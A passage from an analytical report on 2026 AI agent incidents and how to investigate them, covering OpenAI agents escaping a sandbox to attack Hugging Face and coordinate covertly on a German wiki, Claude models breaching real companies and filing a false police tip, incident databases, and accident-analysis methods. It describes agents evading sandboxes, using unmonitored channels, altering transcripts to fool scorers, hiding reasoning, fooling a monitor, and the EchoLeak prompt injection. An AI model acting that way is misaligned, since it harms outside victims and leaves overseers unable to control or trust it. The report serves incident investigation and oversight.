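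The same doubt applies to fixing the test. If every ExploitGym task had been solvable, fewer agents would have had a reason to look for a way out, but agents had started the message board in May while doing quite different work.

AI investigators have an advantage over air-crash investigators, who cannot refly Flight 514 with a clearer instruction from the controller, because a developer can rerun the same model on the same tasks with one condition changed. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. With access to the model and a properly sealed environment, an outside team could remove the unsolvable tasks from half of the runs and compare how many agents in each half tried to escape. This would measure how much the unsolvable tasks affected escape attempts in this test, but not how often agents escape from other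 tests.

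## What other AI incidents and incident databases show

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented AI incident of 2026, but companies, victims and outside researchers found others that year, some of them months after they happened. Comparing several incidents can show who usually notices when an agent misbehaves and how long that takes, which a single case can't. How often agents misbehave is harder to estimate, because the number of known incidents depends on how hard people have looked.

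### Who noticed, and how long it took

Anthropic began looking for incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the company stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next, the earliest from April. During capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a machine to retrieve hidden information, Claude had accessed real systems instead of simulated ones. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

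The incidents did real damage. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with the same name, took credentials and got into a database of production data. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One was a malware scanner at a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

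In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The deletions were not in the July account, so someone who read only that first disclosure would have underestimated the harm.

The Philadelphia police learned of the false homicide tip only when Anthropic told them, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic ended the automated test responsible and added an extra check for future tests, according to the department's statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

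Outsiders exposed the other large case, in which OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a small German site for programmers, as a message board in the spring and early summer of 2026. A volunteer moderator noticed the spam on 2 June (Murtuza, 2026, *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*). Four researchers working with the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, published an investigation on 4 September. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, relaying Reuters, reports that they had found the activity in late August while searching for unauthorised agent behaviour, and that OpenAI officials had already known about it for weeks. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own only after the researchers went public.

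| Case | Event | Who discovered it, and when | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 in outside systems | January 2026 | Anthropic, August or later | Before publication, no date given | September | At least 6 months | No date given |
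| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | 24 May to 2 July | Moderator, 2 June; researchers, late August; OpenAI, weeks before publication | No notice from OpenAI reported | 4 September, by the researchers | 9 days to the moderator, about 3 months to the researchers | None reported |

Two papers give different end dates for DseWiki. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) dates the agents' writing from 24 May to 2 July. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) gives the same start date but an end date of 22 June. The difference does not affect the delays in the table.

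The earliest of Anthropic's April cases resembles the false tip in Philadelphia. It took more than ten weeks to discover and notice followed within days, so a deadline that runs from discovery would have changed little in that case either. In the DseWiki case, the longer delay came after the spam was noticed. The moderator saw it within nine days by Lütje's dates, but the public did not learn who was behind it for another 94 days. A reporting duty on OpenAI could have shortened that delay, depending on when OpenAI first learned of the activity, which it has not said.

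Victims tend to notice incidents that are noisy or leave visible traces. DseWiki's moderator could see strange pages appearing. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the foundation, not OpenAI, found this activity. A single web form message in a spam folder or a few stolen credentials attract much less attention, and in those cases only the developer had records that would show what had happened.

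The table includes only incidents that have been discovered, so the typical delay is probably longer than it suggests. For example, an incident from January 2026 that nobody discovers until 2027 is missing from the table, and its delay will be longer than any of those listed. The table also leaves out some known incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal and others at Google and Meta.

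Some of the cases share a cause. The Next Web notes that the same outside company built the evaluations in all four Anthropic incidents, and that its earlier reporting had linked three breaches at three AI companies to one vendor. A regulator that sorted reports only by developer could miss such a connection, so reports should also name the companies that built and hosted the test.

### The German wiki and its public record

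The DseWiki incident, unlike the Hugging Face case, left a record that anyone can study. The Nightingale researchers recovered the edits from the server logs with the site operator's help and released them.

De Marzo and colleagues describe the timed research test the agents were taking. An agent had to find a number on a public statistics website, then wait, usually for 10 to 90 minutes, for a slightly different version of the question. A full test had five or six such rounds. The sandbox was supposed to stop agents from writing to the open internet, but DseWiki accepted edits through ordinary web requests. An agent on its fourth question could post the questions and answers so far, and another agent still on its second could use them to prepare.

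The moderator could not keep up with the agents. According to Murtuza, agents vandalised the front page and the moderator restored it at least nine times. dpa-AFX reported that some agents registered a username almost identical to an administrator's. One agent noticed that pages were being deleted in alphabetical order and suggested a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 292 of 4,024 pages had been deleted and not recreated when the main activity ended on 22 June.

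Nobody can say exactly how many agents took part, even with a complete edit history. Headlines referred to thousands, but the number depends on what one counts.

| What counts as one agent | Number | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| A name in the original investigation | More than 3,700 | Nightingale researchers |
| A name attached to an edit in the released data | 3,103 | Lütje |
| The same, without accounts flagged as human | 3,099 | De Marzo and colleagues |
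| A name that wrote on a page about the timed test | 1,201 | De Marzo and colleagues |
| A name that appears in the site's request log | 7,254 | Lütje |
| One run of the timed test (an estimate) | About 876 | Lütje |

Counting names is a poor way to count runs, because one agent could invent several names. Lütje instead estimated the number of runs from the random calendar date that the test gave each one. In a simplified version with 365 possible dates, 100 runs would cover only about 88 different dates because some runs would share a date, so a researcher who saw 88 dates could infer about 100 runs. Lütje puts the actual number of runs between 784 and 1,008 if the dates were evenly distributed, and between about 800 and 1,400 under other assumptions.

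The number of edits is uncertain too. The investigators estimated 18,000 posts, and Reuters wrote of more than 15,000 edits. The released data contain 14,591 edits. De Marzo and colleagues removed three accounts flagged as human, which left 13,661. Each of these figures could be right, since some attempted edits never reached the archive.

Outside analysts have also corrected one another and themselves. Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same page at nearly the same time more often than chance would produce. The standard test lists pairs of edits that are close in time, counts how many come from two different agents, then shuffles the agents' names and counts again. In his first attempt, Murtuza accidentally removed every pair by a single agent before running the test. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, so shuffling could only reduce the count, and the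 result looked highly significant. After fixing the error, he found the reverse, with edits by the same agent clustering in time.

The agents may still have cooperated. Murtuza found messages passing on answers, timings or requests in 4,320 revisions, nearly a third of the edits he analysed. It is less clear whether the messages helped. Lütje compared 510 reconstructed groups of agents that left some trace of their progress and found no robust link between how much they coordinated and how far they got. The archive does not contain the agents' true scores, so the cheating may still have worked in some cases.

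De Marzo and colleagues found that newcomers mostly copied what they saw, both in choosing a page and in wording their usernames. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten new ones did too. As at Hugging Face, many agents adopting the same trick therefore do not count as separate cases. Copying also makes it harder to tell which company the agents came from. About half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, but once a few agents had chosen such names, others from any company might have copied them. Traffic from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, was also only suggestive, so the question remained open until OpenAI's confirmation settled it.

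Researchers then searched for similar activity elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents had reached a dozen more websites, and quoted a Nightingale researcher as saying the agents had been active both before and after the period covered by the original report. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) put the number of sites added to the original report at ten. It also said a volunteer group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consisted of a few posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and most had no known link to any company. Regulators should treat them as leads to investigate and not count them as confirmed incidents.

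### Finding six runs among 141,006

Anthropic's July review gives one of the few figures for how rare serious incidents are in a developer's tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six problematic runs, or about one in 23,500. The six runs made up three incidents, and four of the runs were repeats of one exercise and hit the same company.

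If an outside auditor had read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, each run would have had a 1,000/141,006, or 0.71 per cent, chance of being in the sample. The auditor would have had a (1 − 0.0071)⁶, or about 95.8 per cent, chance of missing all six, and so about a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have needed to read about 55,400 runs, or 39 per cent of the total.

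Even an auditor who read the larger sample of 55,400 runs would have had only about a 13 per cent chance of finding all three incidents, because two of them occurred in just one run each. The runs in these incidents also each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model, so a reader might easily overlook the important moment. An auditor who recognised only half of the problematic runs they read would have had to read about 110,800 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing one.

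Random samples can still measure how many common lapses a company fails to report. For rare and serious events, somebody has to search for specific signs, as Anthropic did. But a search can miss whatever its designers did not anticipate. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set in which Claude also had internet access. The company found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently. They contained the fourth incident and brought the number of problematic runs to seven. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore helped the company find an incident before the investigation was complete.

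Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The company reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is reassuring but not conclusive, because Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models, and a reviewer can accept a misleading explanation. When Anthropic tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. The wider search did catch that incident, but nobody knows how many others its reviewer might have misjudged.

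The first scan also discarded about 472 million transcripts. If an auditor read 3,000 of these at random and found no incident, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one, but more than 400,000 incidents could still remain. Sampling the discarded transcripts is worthwhile because it can expose a badly designed filter, but it cannot rule out serious incidents.

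Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote, and it attributes the mistake partly to wanting to disclose quickly. A regulator that wants notice within days should therefore treat the first explanation as provisional and require a later one.

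### Watching for incidents on purpose

Accident reports rarely include the number of times an agent could have gone wrong but did not. The UK AI Security Institute's observations from July 2026 include this number. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. There is no delay between event and discovery to calculate, because the institute was studying the model's behaviour when the actions occurred.

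Ten of 122 runs is 8.2 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions was probably between 4 and 15 per cent. But they may not have been independent. Lütje mentions a case at the institute in which agents used a code repository to leave one another instructions. If something similar happened across these runs, several of the ten could have resulted from one agent's instructions.

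The institute's rate is more than 1,900 times Anthropic's six in 141,006, but this does not mean that the institute tested a far more dangerous model. Anthropic's total covers several models and includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. Anthropic was also looking for unauthorised access to real systems, a higher threshold than an unsanctioned action. A developer could lower its incident rate by adding millions of runs in which nothing could have gone wrong. Any published rate therefore needs a description of what the agents could reach, which safeguards were on and which actions counted as incidents.

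If the institute repeated the test under the same conditions with each new model, it could track a trend without depending on anyone's willingness to report incidents. It would need more runs to distinguish real changes from chance. For example, if a successor took unsanctioned actions in three of 122 runs instead of ten, the drop could still be due to chance, because two models that behaved identically would differ by at least that much, in either direction, nearly one time in ten. The institute would also need to sort the actions by severity, because 19 harmless requests and 19 attempts to steal passwords would produce the same total.

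Tests like this one can reveal a kind of behaviour before it harms anyone, and they give a regulator something to compare with companies' reports. If agents break limits in 8 per cent of a government's test runs and a developer with similar tests reports no incidents for a year, the regulator has good reason to inspect the developer's records. The tests cannot show how often agents cause trouble in ordinary use, where the tasks, tools and safeguards are different.

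### What the incident databases count

Most published totals of AI incidents come from databases that rely on news coverage. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, lets anyone submit a report, usually a link to an article. Editors decide whether each report describes a new incident or one already listed. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023.

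The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by type of risk, cause and severity. The classification makes the cases easier to search, but the tracker adds no independent evidence of how many incidents there are, so finding a rise in a category in both sources does not confirm it.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. It collects news articles, groups those that seem to describe the same event, and generates a summary and a classification. Software can cover far more articles than a small team of editors, but it can also produce duplicate and inconsistent entries. The monitor created at least three entries for the DseWiki case within three days. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the incident to May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack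 German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. Two days later, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combined the incident with the attack on Hugging Face.

The monitor recorded one incident as three entries, one of which also covers a second incident. Counting entries by the year in their summaries would place the same events in 2023 and 2024 as well as 2026. Three entries are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but they are a good reason to read a sample of the monitor's entries before relying on its totals.

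Totals of this kind can take on a more alarming meaning as people repeat them. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote that news outlets had recorded 10,000 AI "safety incidents" since 2014. That figure came from the OECD's monitor and covered harms ranging from physical injury to reputational damage. Very few of the cases involved an agent escaping human control. The figure also doesn't measure how many accidents happen inside AI laboratories, because these seldom reach the news unless a company or a victim discloses them.

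The centre has since looked for loss-of-control cases outside the news by searching posts on X in which people shared their exchanges with AI systems. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it identified nearly 700 incidents that it considered related to scheming. Scheming here roughly means that a system appeared to pursue aims its user had not given it, often by deceiving the user. The monthly number of incidents rose about fivefold over the period. This method can find small incidents that no journalist would cover and no company has announced, but it depends on what users notice and choose to post. A screenshot rarely includes the full instructions, so a reader often cannot tell whether the system deceived anyone, made an ordinary mistake or did what an earlier message had asked.

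Media attention can make incidents look more concentrated in time than they were. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the Nightingale researchers found DseWiki the following month. As a result, the public learned of all the cases in the delay table between July and October 2026, although one of the incidents dates from January. Plotted by disclosure date, the cases look like a sudden crisis that summer, but the incidents are spread over at least seven months. A database should record when each incident happened, was discovered and was disclosed, but most news reports do not give all three dates.

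The databases also do not record how much people use AI, and incident counts alone do not give the rate of incidents per use. Consider a year in which reported incidents rise by 56 per cent and people report the same share of incidents as before. The rate has fallen by 22 per cent if use has doubled, but risen by 42 per cent if use has grown by only 10 per cent. For AI agents, the best measure of use might be the number of runs, or hours of work, in which an agent could affect systems outside its sandbox. Usually only developers have these figures, and a reporting regime could require them to supply the totals even in months without incidents.

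## Methods for finding the causes of a loss of control

A regulator needs to know why agents break their limits, not only how often, before it can choose a remedy. Safety engineers have some methods for tracing an accident back to its causes and others for finding hazards before an accident happens. The method an investigator chooses affects which causes they find, and therefore which rules seem worth writing.

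### Timelines and fault trees

Investigators usually begin with a timeline. The timeline should record when each event happened, how the investigators know, and when each team learned of it. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of the shared package server on 26 June. An alert the next day led staff to suspicious activity on the server, but by OpenAI's account they did not find the administrator-level break-in until 5 July. A timeline that left out the date of discovery would make it look as though staff had knowingly let agents control the server for nine days.

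The date an account starts from also affects how it explains the incident. The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues covered events from 26 June. OpenAI's account goes back to 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a workaround, tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, and happened to leave a file there. An account that starts with the July tests would describe the escape but leave out the habit that had developed over the previous two months.

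A timeline gives the order of events but does not show which of them were necessary for the outcome. For that, an investigator can draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted outcome and works backwards. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. At each step the analyst lists the conditions that could have produced the event above. An "and" joins conditions that all had to be present, and an "or" joins alternatives. A simple tree for the Hugging Face break-in might have two levels:

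- Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers if they have a reason to go there, *and* can reach the internet, *and* find a weakness at Hugging Face, *and* nobody stops them in time.
- They can reach the internet if they find a flaw in the package server *or* some other way out.

Removing any one of the "and" conditions would have prevented the break-in, whereas blocking internet access required closing every route. An analyst who knows how often each part fails can also calculate the probability of the outcome. Suppose a server has two unrelated flaws, and agents have a 10 per cent chance of finding each. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, and repairing one flaw cuts it to 10 per cent.

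That arithmetic works for valves, because repairing one valve does not make another more likely to fail. But agents that can't use one flaw may spend longer looking for another, so the true chance after the repair could be well above 10 per cent. When OpenAI repaired its package server on 6 July, agents found another way through it within about a day of the tests resuming.

Carlucci and colleagues had two other reasons for rejecting fault trees in their own study of loss of control. Fault trees trace harm to failed parts, so they can miss harm that arises when every part works as designed. They also assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

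### Layers of defence

The psychologist James Reason, who set out his theory in *Human Error* (1990), described an organisation's defences as a series of layers, each with its own weaknesses. An accident happens when the weaknesses line up like the holes in slices of Swiss cheese, so the theory is known as the Swiss cheese model. Reason separated active failures, which are mistakes by people at the scene, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses created earlier by designers or managers that may go unnoticed for years. In the crash of TWA Flight 514, the captain's early descent was the active failure and the ambiguous air traffic procedures were a latent condition.

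An investigator using Reason's model asks what had weakened each layer, and since when. In the Hugging Face case the layers would include the sandbox, the limits on network traffic, the security alerts, the on-call staff and Hugging Face's own defences. This method finds causes that an investigator looking only for the last mistake would miss. For example, OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for the package server, so they could leave each other messages there without breaking into anything.

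Picturing defenses as separate slices can also mislead, because the layers may not be independent. If five independent layers each stop nine attacks out of ten, only one attack in 100,000 gets through all five. But at OpenAI, several layers depended on the same package server, so a weakness in that server opened holes in all of them at once. OpenAI now lists the independence of security controls among its lessons from the incident.

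Reason's model is weaker at explaining why sensible people left a hole open. After an accident, an investigator can easily draw a hole wherever the accident passed through and conclude that somebody should have closed it.

### Why each decision seemed right at the time

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure of control in her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). A controller in STAMP is any person, organisation or machine that directs a process, such as a pilot, an on-call engineer, an automated monitor or a regulator. The controller acts on a picture of the process and uses feedback to keep that picture accurate. If the picture is wrong or out of date, a controller can cause an accident by doing what would normally be the right thing.

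Leveson's method for investigating accidents with this model is CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. It has five steps:

1. Collect the events and define the loss and the hazard that led to it.
2. Draw the control structure that should have prevented the loss, with each controller's responsibilities and sources of feedback.
3. For each controller, establish what it did or failed to do, why that seemed right at the time, and what feedback it lacked.
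4. Look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or safeguards that people had gradually relaxed.
5. Recommend changes, and check later that they work.

On Flight 514, the captain and the controllers had different ideas of who was responsible for a safe descent. Each side acted reasonably on its own idea, and neither received feedback that they disagreed. CAST leads investigators to the wording of the clearance, which had confused other crews too, whereas an inquiry that stopped at "pilot error" might have recommended more training for captains.

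CAST depends on candid interviews and good records, because without them the investigator can only guess why a decision seemed right at the time. It also gives no probabilities and has no obvious stopping point. An investigator can move from the on-call engineer to the manager who set the staffing, then to the board that set the budget and the legislators who left the company unregulated. All of them may have contributed, but a report that blames them all gives a regulator little idea of where to start.

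### Looking for hazards before an accident

Carlucci and colleagues applied three forward-looking methods to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. They reconstructed the company from public documents and assumed it had substantial safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code and at least some sandboxing. They then looked for ways it could still lose control.

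In Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), analysts check an early description of how a system will run to see whether every control has someone to carry it out and feedback to guide them. AI companies publish no such description, so researchers assembled one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with technical reports, California's SB 53 and the EU's rules. They divided it into 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Many concerned the adequacy of technical controls, for example whether a human review about 30 minutes after an agent finishes its work comes soon enough.

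The documents said less about who is in charge. Four control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may use;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and producing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

SB 53 requires companies to report incidents, but a person or team must be assigned to notice and report them. The documents also name an officer who may authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but no one with the matching power to cut back its use. Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in the public record and that companies may have assigned the jobs internally. However, they could count a control as present in their composite even if only one company described it, so a single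 company's documents might have more gaps than the composite.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the counterpart of CAST for finding hazards before an accident happens. Analysts take each control action and consider four ways it could be unsafe: nobody takes it, somebody takes it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. In one example from the study, a safety team shuts down an agent too late to prevent the damage. The team may have been waiting for approval, or the alert may have been stuck in a queue. The shutdown command works in both cases, so testing it would not reveal the problem.

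The researchers generated about 250 such scenarios with help from a language model, checked them, and had another copy of the model group them into 35 types. In one type, staff assume somebody else is dealing with the problem. In another, a long run of harmless alerts makes staff slow to react to a real one.

With the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts look for harm that arises from ordinary variation in the work even though no control has failed. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns:

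- Controls loosen together. Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that rarely find anything and review more code in the same time, and each change seems sensible by itself.
- A new model arrives overnight, but the monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- Code and tests written by agents become the standard by which reviewers judge the agents' later work.
- Reviewers read an agent's explanation along with its code, and check whether the code fits the explanation when they should be judging it independently.

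Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. That makes the remaining four somewhat more credible, but nobody has yet shown that they occur in a real company. The study relied on public sources, which describe how companies say they work. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could draw the control structure differently and find different hazards. They did not rank the hazards because they had no frequency data.

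To test companies' findings, an auditor would need figures that the companies seldom publish, such as the time from alert to intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the sandbox rules. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

The Hugging Face case shows another weakness of forward-looking analysis, which is only as reliable as the safeguards it assumes. The generic company had structural limits on communication between agents, although its description acknowledged that models might discover unmonitored channels. OpenAI's agents discovered one and used it to organise the attack. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to analysing agents that deliberately work around controls.

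### What an investigator of agents needs

The methods from other industries have no categories for training data or written reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework that includes both, with three classes of cause. The paper illustrates it with EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot send private data to an attacker. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

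| Class of cause | What it covers | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the software around the model | Copilot's software did not filter out the hidden instructions or block the outgoing data |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | An attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read |
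| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model took the hidden text for a user's request, or recognised it as suspicious and obeyed anyway |

"Cognitive error" describes an agent's observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. The two possible errors in EchoLeak require different remedies. A model that cannot recognise hostile text needs a way to distinguish it from a user's request, while a model that recognises the text but follows it anyway needs training to refuse. Public accounts of EchoLeak do not establish which error occurred.

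Ezell and colleagues say that settling such questions requires activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools. The first report should include the exact model version, the tools it could use, and logs with private details removed. The company should keep the rest for investigators, including full logs of every component's inputs and outputs and a record of changes to the model's training and surrounding software. In serious cases, investigators may also need the same model in the same environment to rerun the events.

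A record of changes to an AI system can matter as much as its logs. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI later said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who had only the conversation logs could see the flattery but not the changes that may have caused it.

How long logs are kept should depend on how long it takes to discover incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and at least six months to discover the attack of January 2026. A 30-day limit on test logs would have destroyed the evidence in both cases.

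The framework doesn't cover organisational causes well. Ezell and colleagues drew on an aviation scheme that gives supervision and organisational influences separate levels, but their three classes mostly concern the agent and its surroundings. A decision by on-call staff to let a test continue doesn't fit well into any of them. It would appear in the records of approvals and escalations that Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve. Sidhu and colleagues also describe a classification scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures, in which analysts mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Early incident reports could use the same labels, since companies often change their explanations later.

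### The Hugging Face case, controller by controller

The table below is this report's own illustration of how a CAST analysis of the case might begin. It takes the published facts as given, and the last column lists ideas to test, not recommendations.

| Controller | Missing feedback | Contributing factor | Candidate rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents in the test | Whether their task was possible, and whether a scorer would check their method | Impossible tasks, and budgets that let some agents run for days | Give agents an accepted way to report that a task is impossible |
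| Teams training the models, from May | Whether agents were earning rewards by breaking limits | Training reinforced probing and improvised messages | Check a sample of rewarded runs for broken limits before training continues |
| On-call staff, 27 June | That agents had taken administrator control of the server a day earlier | Staff could let a test continue after agents had used the server to reach the wider network | Stop the test until someone outside the testing team approves a restart |
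| Incident-response leaders, 5 to 7 July | That agents were using the server to communicate | Other staff had seen the messages in May and June | Keep one record of agents' broken limits, and review it before any restart |
| Engineers repairing the server, 5 and 6 July | Whether another route to the internet remained | One server linked the agents to each other and to the internet | Have a separate team attack the repaired system before tests resume |
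| Hugging Face's security staff, 11 to 13 July | Who was running the agents and could stop them | Nothing clearly labelled the traffic as an OpenAI test | Require test traffic to carry an identifier and an emergency contact |

The agents count as controllers because they directed tools and acted on their understanding of the situation, which was partly wrong. Correcting their mistaken belief about the scorer might have removed their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. But they would also have learned that cheating would succeed, so giving them a way to report truthfully that a task is impossible is the better candidate for a fix.

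The important CAST question about the on-call staff is why letting the test continue seemed right to them, which OpenAI has not explained. One plausible reason is that the agents were taking a hacking test. Such a test is supposed to produce suspicious network activity, so staff who trace the activity to the test may think they have found an innocent explanation. If so, they needed an alert that separated attacks on permitted targets from all other attacks, and more alerts of the same kind would not have helped.

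A rule that stopped every test after any alert would interrupt a lot of work. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents escalated about 1,000 moderately serious cases in five months, or six or seven a day. The alert on 27 June came from a different monitoring tool, but if its alerts were similarly frequent, staff might hesitate to stop work each time. A narrower trigger, such as an agent reaching a machine outside its own sandbox, would be less disruptive. An investigator could compare possible triggers by applying each to a few months of old alerts and counting how many harmless tests it would have stopped.

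Requiring an identifier on test traffic is probably the weakest candidate. Traffic from agents that leave by an unplanned route may not carry the identifier, and those are the cases in which a victim would need it most. The table also covers only the two companies' staff. A full CAST analysis would also cover executives, boards and regulators, but the published accounts contain little about what they knew or decided.

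### Reruns, reasoning and altered logs

An agent's run is hard to repeat because the same model can respond differently to the same instructions. Ezell and colleagues therefore want companies to record the model version, random seeds and other settings. Those records would not be enough to recreate the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents reacted to one another and to live websites. Wijk and colleagues also could not rerun the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down.

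A failed attempt to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that the suspected cause was wrong. If a behaviour appears in one run out of 200 on average, an investigator who repeats the run 100 times has about a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.995¹⁰⁰). The investigator would need about 600 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

An agent's written reasoning may state why it did something, but Ezell and colleagues warn that the stated reasons do not always match the process that produced the action. They cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Anthropic ran into the same problem when it had to withdraw its early claims about what Claude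 had believed during its attacks on real companies.

Training can make the reasoning less reliable. Ezell and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating could lead it to hide the thought and cheat anyway. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning, and can also use the record of changes to find out.

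Stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An investigator could run agents based on a comparable model in a sealed environment and truthfully tell half of them that nothing would read their transcripts. If those agents attacked as often as the others, the scorer was probably not their real reason.

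The logs may be incomplete or false. Wijk and colleagues found that most of their transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because its computing environment had been reset. Some agents tried to cause such resets to remove evidence. At least 20 per cent of agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and some did alter them. In the cases the team saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but false entries also mislead human investigators.

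The known method of falsifying entries required preparations visible in the transcript, so a careful reader could tell where to start distrusting it. A later method might leave no such trace. A company can reduce the risk by copying each action to a log that the agent cannot reach. Investigators can also compare the developer's logs with records that the developer does not hold, as Hugging Face did with logs from the agents' outside sandbox.

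### A misaligned model or a faulty test

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks and says the models were operating under reduced safeguards. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The test also had serious faults, including impossible tasks and a server that provided a route to the internet.

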